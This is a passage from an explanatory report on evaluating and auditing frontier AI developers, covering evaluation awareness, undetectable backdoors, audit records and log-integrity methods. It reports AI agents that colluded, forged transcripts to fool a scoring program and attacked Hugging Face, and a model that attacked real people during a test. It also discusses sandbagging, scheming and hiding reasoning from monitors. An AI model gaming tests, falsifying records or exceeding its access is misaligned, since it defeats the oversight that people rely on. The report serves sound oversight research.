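Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model scored how much awareness of a test had shaped a choice. By this measure, awareness affected a choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic does not estimate how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed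 for better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the model's good results.

Experiments on other models suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

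Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their runs. By the sampling formula, they need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 299 if the model recognised no tests. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will be enough. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that a test can remain informative about real use only if its designers allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to design such tests.

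Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing in the test is real.

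### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues investigated this in an August 2026 study for the AI research organisation Transluce. In practice, a model can easily recognise a user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for example, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text that the model reads.

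The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The first group was well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second had invented names but the same employers, to separate the effect of a famous name from that of an affiliation. The third was celebrities from other fields, and the fourth was ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. The researchers used each identity in four tasks, with 100 items per set-up. Claude models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled possibly harmful requests.

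The effects were small on average but much larger for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be one of several well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve a hard problem. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

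Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly so in 16 (in the statistical sense). However, when the researchers ran all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, her name ranked only 45th in influence.

The models' reasoning seldom mentioned a possible test or the recognised user. In 14,066 trials of the main experiment, an automated judge found mentions of a possible test in 1.5% and of the recognised user in 0.84%. Some older models mentioned these things much more often. When the user was Askell, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in its reasoning in 30% of trials, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%.

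The study did not measure dangerous abilities, and Zhong and colleagues do not consider the behaviour they found obviously harmful. But many behaviour tests use made-up names and companies, so they may miss anything a model does only with real and important people. Conversely, a well-known safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may not see how it treats an ordinary customer.

### The model tested and the model in use

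Developers often give outside testers an early version of a model so that the results arrive before release. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot.

Even a later checkpoint of the same model may be more capable. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. However, the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

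The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The score was high enough for second place, but it belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had called the tested version experimental in its announcement, but LMArena responded that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

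Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone draws a wrong conclusion by treating part of a system as the whole. An evaluator might make this error by testing a model alone and then vouching for a product that adds internet access and other software. Another might check every product on sale but overlook a more capable model that only the company's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

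A correct result can also go out of date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software, and users find new things to do with them. A product's settings may gradually move away from those an auditor examined, which engineers call configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold.

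### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer could give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until an input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under common cryptographic assumptions, testers cannot find some backdoors.

Their first result concerns black-box access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so telling the two models apart would take an impossibly long time if forging a signature does.

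This argument applies to any machine learning model. A tester with white-box access, who can also read the model's weights and code, might still notice the part that checks signatures. The second result shows that for certain simple learning methods, which train a classifier on randomly chosen features of the data, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and all its training data. The dishonest trainer can use the prescribed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm needs.

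Both results assume that the trainer plants the backdoor, that the tester has realistic limits on computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The white-box proof does not cover the way companies train large language models, and neither result implies that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), backdoors created by tampering with training data are of a different kind, so the theorem does not show that they are impossible to detect.

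A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and three co-authors, proves this for some problems whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Training away sandbagging without detecting it is a similar idea, but it has no proof.

The theorem matters most when a checker suspects the developer of fraud, because no set of black-box tests can then rule out a hidden behaviour. The white-box result means that an inspector may need to know where the random numbers came from, as well as which data and algorithm the developer used.

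### Ways to make a false pass less likely

The best-supported way to uncover hidden abilities is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct answers from the same kind of test before measuring what it can do. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer allows it to train the model. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 relied on API access, which lets a tester send inputs and receive outputs, and on some information from Anthropic.

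White-box checks can help with evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see inside models because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. It cites the steering tests on Claude Mythos Preview, in which evaluators changed the model's internal activity. If a model behaves worse when evaluators weaken its internal sense that it is being tested, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

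Reading a model's internal activity is not yet reliable enough to establish whether the model is sandbagging. In the auditing games, a probe for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged honest models with unusual behavior. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, although it would have done somewhat better if it had.

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks drew on work its staff had actually given to models, and Zhong and colleagues' results are a reason to include real names. But a hacking test can be too realistic if it leaves the model a route to real computers, as AISI's July incident showed. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testers therefore have to make the setting convincing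 while keeping it isolated, and the model may recognize the test from the restrictions that isolate it.

Monitoring real use avoids the question of whether tests are realistic, since it covers the actual product and its users. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Monitoring can catch behaviour that no tester thought to look for, but by then someone may already have used the capability to do harm.

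Monitoring AI models is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one model to watch another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. If a model seldom mentions its awareness of a test, for example, the monitor has little evidence of that awareness. Monitoring is harder still for outsiders, because developers hold the records of real use and those records contain customers' private conversations.

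## Inspecting how an AI developer works: records, logs and staff

A developer's computers record much of what happens while staff train, test and use a model. An inspector who reads those records and questions the staff can learn what no test of the finished model would show, such as how many tests the company ran and what it did about bad results.

### What an inspector can examine

Brundage and colleagues list the information that auditors of an AI developer would need. Each kind of evidence answers different questions.

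| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs, data and reward settings | What the developer taught or rewarded, and when it changed course | What the model actually learned |
| Test logs | Failed and repeated runs, and how hard testers tried to elicit an ability | Flaws in the test itself |
| Compute records | Large training runs that the company did not mention | Work on chips outside the records |
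| Incident reports | What went wrong and how quickly staff responded | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Release decisions | Who approved a model, when, and on what evidence | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Logs of internal use | When staff began using a model and what it could access | Use outside the logged systems |
| Interviews | How daily practice differs from written policy | What staff do not know or will not say |

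Inspectors can use compute records to find work that a company has not declared. If the jobs it declared account for only 70% of the work its chips did in June, an inspector can ask about the other 30%. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically hard, and expect that auditors doing less thorough audits will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

Incident reports matter more now that developers use agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 that METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Investigators would try to find out why an agent misbehaved and how its training contributed.

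In interviews, staff can explain a puzzling log or disclose something that no log contains. Regulators learned how Volkswagen's software worked partly from an employee, and the Ranbaxy case began with a former manager's disclosures.

### Tracing one claim through dated records

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "We tested the model before using it internally." The inspector first has to establish what the sentence means. "The model" could be any of dozens of checkpoints, and "tested" could mean one automated check or a month of evaluations. "Using it internally" presumably doesn't include running the tests, but it might include a trial by a few engineers.

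The inspector and the company should agree on these definitions before anyone opens the logs, so that neither can adjust them to fit the results. Suppose they agree that a set evaluation had to finish, and a named manager had to approve the result, before anyone gave the checkpoint real work. The inspector then requests records from several separate systems and puts them in order. In this invented example, they show the following:

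| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 18:10 | Training log | Computer saves checkpoint A |
| March 3, 09:00 | Test log | Evaluation of A begins |
| March 4, 14:25 | Internal use log | A research team's coding agent starts running on A |
| March 5, 11:40 | Test log | Evaluation ends and A passes |
| March 5, 16:00 | Decision record | Manager approves A for internal use |
| March 12, 10:30 | Internal use log | The coding agent switches to checkpoint B |

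Checkpoint A was doing real work about 21 hours before its evaluation ended. The test log has no entry at all for checkpoint B.

The discrepancies might have innocent explanations, such as the two systems recording times in different time zones or the research team running part of the evaluation. The inspector interviews the engineer who maintains the coding agent and learns that it automatically switches to the newest checkpoint. This would explain both discrepancies, and it suggests that other models also entered internal use too early. The inspector now has to check those models, just as the quality unit in a medicine factory has to check other batches.

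The finding should be no broader than the evidence. The inspector can report that checkpoint A entered internal use before its evaluation ended, and that the company has no record of evaluating checkpoint B. If every date had been in the right order, the records would have confirmed the claim but would not have shown that the test was any good. To judge that, the inspector could rerun some of the tests, and could look for an earlier model that failed and check whether the failure delayed its use. All of this depends on staff not having altered the logs, which technical safeguards can partly ensure.

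### The four AI Assurance Levels

An inspector with three weeks and only written policies to read would not have found the problem with checkpoint A. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make such differences in time and access visible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column gives their forecast at the time.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Ready by |
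|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several checkpoints and their written reasoning, written statements from the company, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, compute and decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
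| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, internal safety messages, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. The auditor can detect dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor cannot detect abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal, practices that differ from the documents, or deliberate concealment.

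At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and use statistical checks to confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. An audit at this level can reveal carelessness, cherry-picked results and breaches of internal rules, so it could have caught the early use of checkpoint A. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

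AAL-3 auditors can examine any system or decision, and they follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most concealment, including large undeclared training runs if the compute records are good enough. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

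AAL-4 is for those sceptics. It borrows from arms control treaty verification and might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams would work independently, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

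### From assurances to document reviews

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that METR published on August 7, 2025, in partnership with the company. METR tested the model's outputs and also sought assurances from OpenAI about the training. It needed them partly because it was using the model's written reasoning as evidence, and that reasoning is less informative if training has taught the model to make it look good. OpenAI's answers gave METR information it could not have obtained from tests, but they were still statements by the company, the kind of evidence typical of AAL-1.

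In 2026 METR began to review the arguments behind Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy and other internal material to examine Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was doing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

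In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how Opus 4.6 was being used. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

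METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, which it would probably have rejected on the basis of the report alone. Its own tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR's confidence in the March review also came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. Both times, METR found weak arguments by reading the company's documents, and evidence about the model's outputs did much to support the conclusion.

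### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's next project, a pilot assessment of the AI agents they were using internally. METR reported on it in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models. It could also read the models' chains of thought.

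METR assessed whether agents might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted it. The assessment covered only four weeks, from February 16 to March 16, and its main conclusion was a judgement about what agents could plausibly do. OpenAI's agents provided much more direct evidence of this in July.

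### The attack on Hugging Face

Early that month, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through a specified security flaw. The benchmark's creators had accidentally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the system they downloaded software from.

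METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to forge the code that would prove a successful break-in. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to fool the program. Some found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and hoped to find information about the scoring at Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company, and they ran their own code on its servers.

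A rule requiring tests before internal use would not have prevented this incident, because it happened during a test. A developer could comply with such a rule and still lose control of its agents during the tests.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and examined the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

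At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this set's limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. FDA inspectors do much the same when they trace a result on a certificate back to the laboratory's raw data.

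The transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators' automated search found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

At OpenAI, the models under investigation had also falsified some of their own records, whereas at Ranbaxy people falsified the records of a product. To deceive the scoring program, the models developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries. The forgeries that investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

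OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. OpenAI maintains in its own published technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. Checking that report was outside METR's remit, so its investigation neither confirms nor contradicts the claim.

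### Why the final checkpoint is not enough

The incident became a leading example in arguments for giving outsiders access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst harms could occur while a company is using a model internally before release, and that risk often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, a model may be more dangerous if the company does not monitor every place where staff use it.

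The argument is strongest for the model behind about 95% of the agents. It was a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, so there might never have been a pre-release test. Most or all of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. METR had published an evaluation of Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the message board appeared. The timing of that test was less of a problem than its conditions, because testers would probably have needed to give many agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate to see this behaviour.

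Training records might have given an earlier warning. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An outsider who read the training transcripts in June could have asked what would happen if the same models took part in a large hacking test.

Knowing how a model was trained can also change how its outputs should be interpreted. Suppose a developer means to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the work, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them.

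Someone who read only the finished model's reasoning would see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might conclude that the training had worked. An inspector who knew about the penalty would suspect that the model had partly learned to stop mentioning them. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning. An outsider would need training records to confirm that a developer had followed such a policy.

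Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three ways to look for such problems. Evaluators could test checkpoints from different stages of training, which might catch a bad tendency before the model learns to hide it. They could inspect the training data and the rewards, where a misplaced penalty should be visible. Or they could review how staff responded to warning signs.

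Apollo considers these decisions important because a series of reasonable repairs can have much the same effect as penalising the reasoning directly. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by adding training examples in which the reasoning looks better, they may end up training the model to produce reassuring text. The finished model's reasoning might then look excellent, and an inspector would need the record of repairs to find out why.

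Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. It argues that scheming can go undetected in a final checkpoint only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and people cannot understand its reasoning. In that case, assessing the training run would help only if the scheming had been easier to detect earlier. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain, and it plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. There is also no agreed standard for how many repairs are too many, so an inspector could document every repair and still be unable to say whether the model is safe.

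Practical objections to these assessments are easier to address. Evaluators could work during training, so the assessments need not delay a release. To protect trade secrets, a developer could start by sharing data from an old training run, or only the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had already started a much longer inspection at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

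METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which no test of a single model can show because it depends on the whole organisation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%.

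Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe most of what was redacted. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the question.

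Other inspections have begun since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with such access can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

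OpenAI agreed to two pilots in November. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

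*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a plan based on four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it in internal use, and that staff would detect any reasoning about it. Only the second claim is mainly about test results. To check the first and third, an evaluator needs training and usage records. However, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot to part of one model's training, which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

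Measured against the January forecast, these inspections have reached parts of AAL-2. METR spent months at Anthropic, saw computing data and interviewed staff. But each inspection has covered one topic or incident, whereas a full AAL-2 audit would examine the company's safety and security more broadly. No inspection so far has come close to the years of unrestricted access that AAL-3 would require.

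### Too much material, or the wrong material

An inspector with more access can end up with more material than anyone can read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

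These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data in a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the request was malicious. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, but considered the work completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The investigation used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire AAL-1 audit would cost.

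A company can also mislead people with accurate documents by choosing what to show them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was.

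METR noticed the difference because it had both versions. The difference would have been harder to notice if Anthropic had also chosen the contents of the private version. An inspector should therefore request records by a rule, such as every transcript that mentions the message board, and test a random sample for gaps, as the Hugging Face investigators eventually did.

Even a sound finding may be out of date by the time it is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks later. Such a warning is much less useful after that long, particularly if the company has been training new models in the meantime.

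Inspections can also turn into box-ticking, which Brundage and colleagues want quality standards to prevent. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its assessment of one type of chemical and biological risk as a result. Throughout that time, an inspector with a checklist could have confirmed that Anthropic had classifiers and a policy for using them. To find the gap, someone would have had to send prohibited requests through each route into the product, or compare the classifiers' logs with the traffic they should have screened.

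## Making development records hard to falsify

When inspectors arrived early at a Ranbaxy laboratory, they found workers backdating forms. An engineer at an AI company could edit a log just as easily, and an inspector who read it later might not notice. Cryptography, special chips and statistical tests can expose some of these edits, but each can prove only a narrow claim.

### Hash-chained logs

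A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A hash-chained log calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose the company that started using checkpoint A too early had kept such a log. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones often have 64.

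| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2, 18:10: checkpoint A saved | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | March 4, 14:25: coding agent starts running on A | 7c1e | b08d |
| 3 | March 5, 11:40: evaluation ends and A passes | b08d | 42fa |

If a manager deletes entry 2 to hide the early use, entry 3 refers to a fingerprint, b08d, that no longer belongs to any entry. The manager can repair the chain in a fraction of a second by recalculating entry 3 from 7c1e, but the log's final fingerprint will no longer be 42fa. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the company already has a copy of 42fa. An auditor who received it on March 5 can recalculate the chain in June and see that someone has changed the log.

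The auditor's copy proves that the entries existed by March 5 and have not changed since, but not that they were true when written or that the company logged everything. The company could also show different logs to different people, unless it publishes the fingerprints where everyone can compare them.

### Attestation of what code ran

Some chips can report which software they are running, a process called attestation. They do this with an enclave, an encrypted area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the hash with that of the program both sides agreed to run. In tests described in *EnclaveX* (2026), this took about 1.2 seconds.

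*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test built on this principle. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions into an enclave, and the developer sends an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. This process keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. Customers can later check that the model they are using has the same hash as the tested model.

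The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors, because its enclaves could not use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 that a GPU without an enclave cost. The same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, so using slower processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then slightly more than doubled it.

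Other trials have used enclaves on GPUs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute AISI used stand-ins for their secrets, namely the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including only 71 seconds to move the files and run the test.

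*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with real secrets that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, so it could not train a later model on the prompts.

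Enclaves are vulnerable because the developer under suspicion may have the machine in its own building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclave designers have kept running costs low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to decide which software counts as approved. In Anthropic's design for confidential computing, this is determined by a key server. The company has considered letting outside parties check the code and run their own key servers, which would matter a great deal if Anthropic were the company under inspection.

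### Proof that a model came from the declared training

An attested test identifies the model by its hash but does not show how the developer trained it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check this. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order used, the training code and the saved checkpoints. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need less.

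Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a piece of training data d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on texts held back from training − loss on d.

If the developer says it used a batch of data between checkpoints 6 and 7, M for that batch should jump at checkpoint 7. Invented checkpoints do not show the jump. If the auditor samples 1% of the data, the new tests add only about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

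A dishonest developer might search for a false dataset that happens to lead to the finished model. To make this harder, the developer has to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the dataset then produces a completely different order, which the checkpoints will not match. If part of the training transcript still looks suspicious, the auditor retrains that segment and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones, allowing for small differences between machines.

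In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, these tests caught transcripts that joined two separate training runs and transcripts with invented intermediate checkpoints. The tests could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, which might be enough to plant a backdoor. Retraining random segments is unlikely to help, because an auditor who retrains 10 of 1,000 segments has a 1% chance of picking the only altered one.

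Choi and colleagues designed their tests partly in response to attacks on an earlier method, proof-of-learning. The tests dealt with every such attack published by then, but they have no mathematical guarantee against new ones. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the data does not exist until training is under way. It therefore does not cover the stage where a developer might reward the wrong behaviour.

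### Whether the public gets the model that was audited

A developer could pass an audit with one model and serve customers another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the public service, then checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. In audits that cost less than a dollar each, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

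A mismatch does not prove fraud, because the service may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks.

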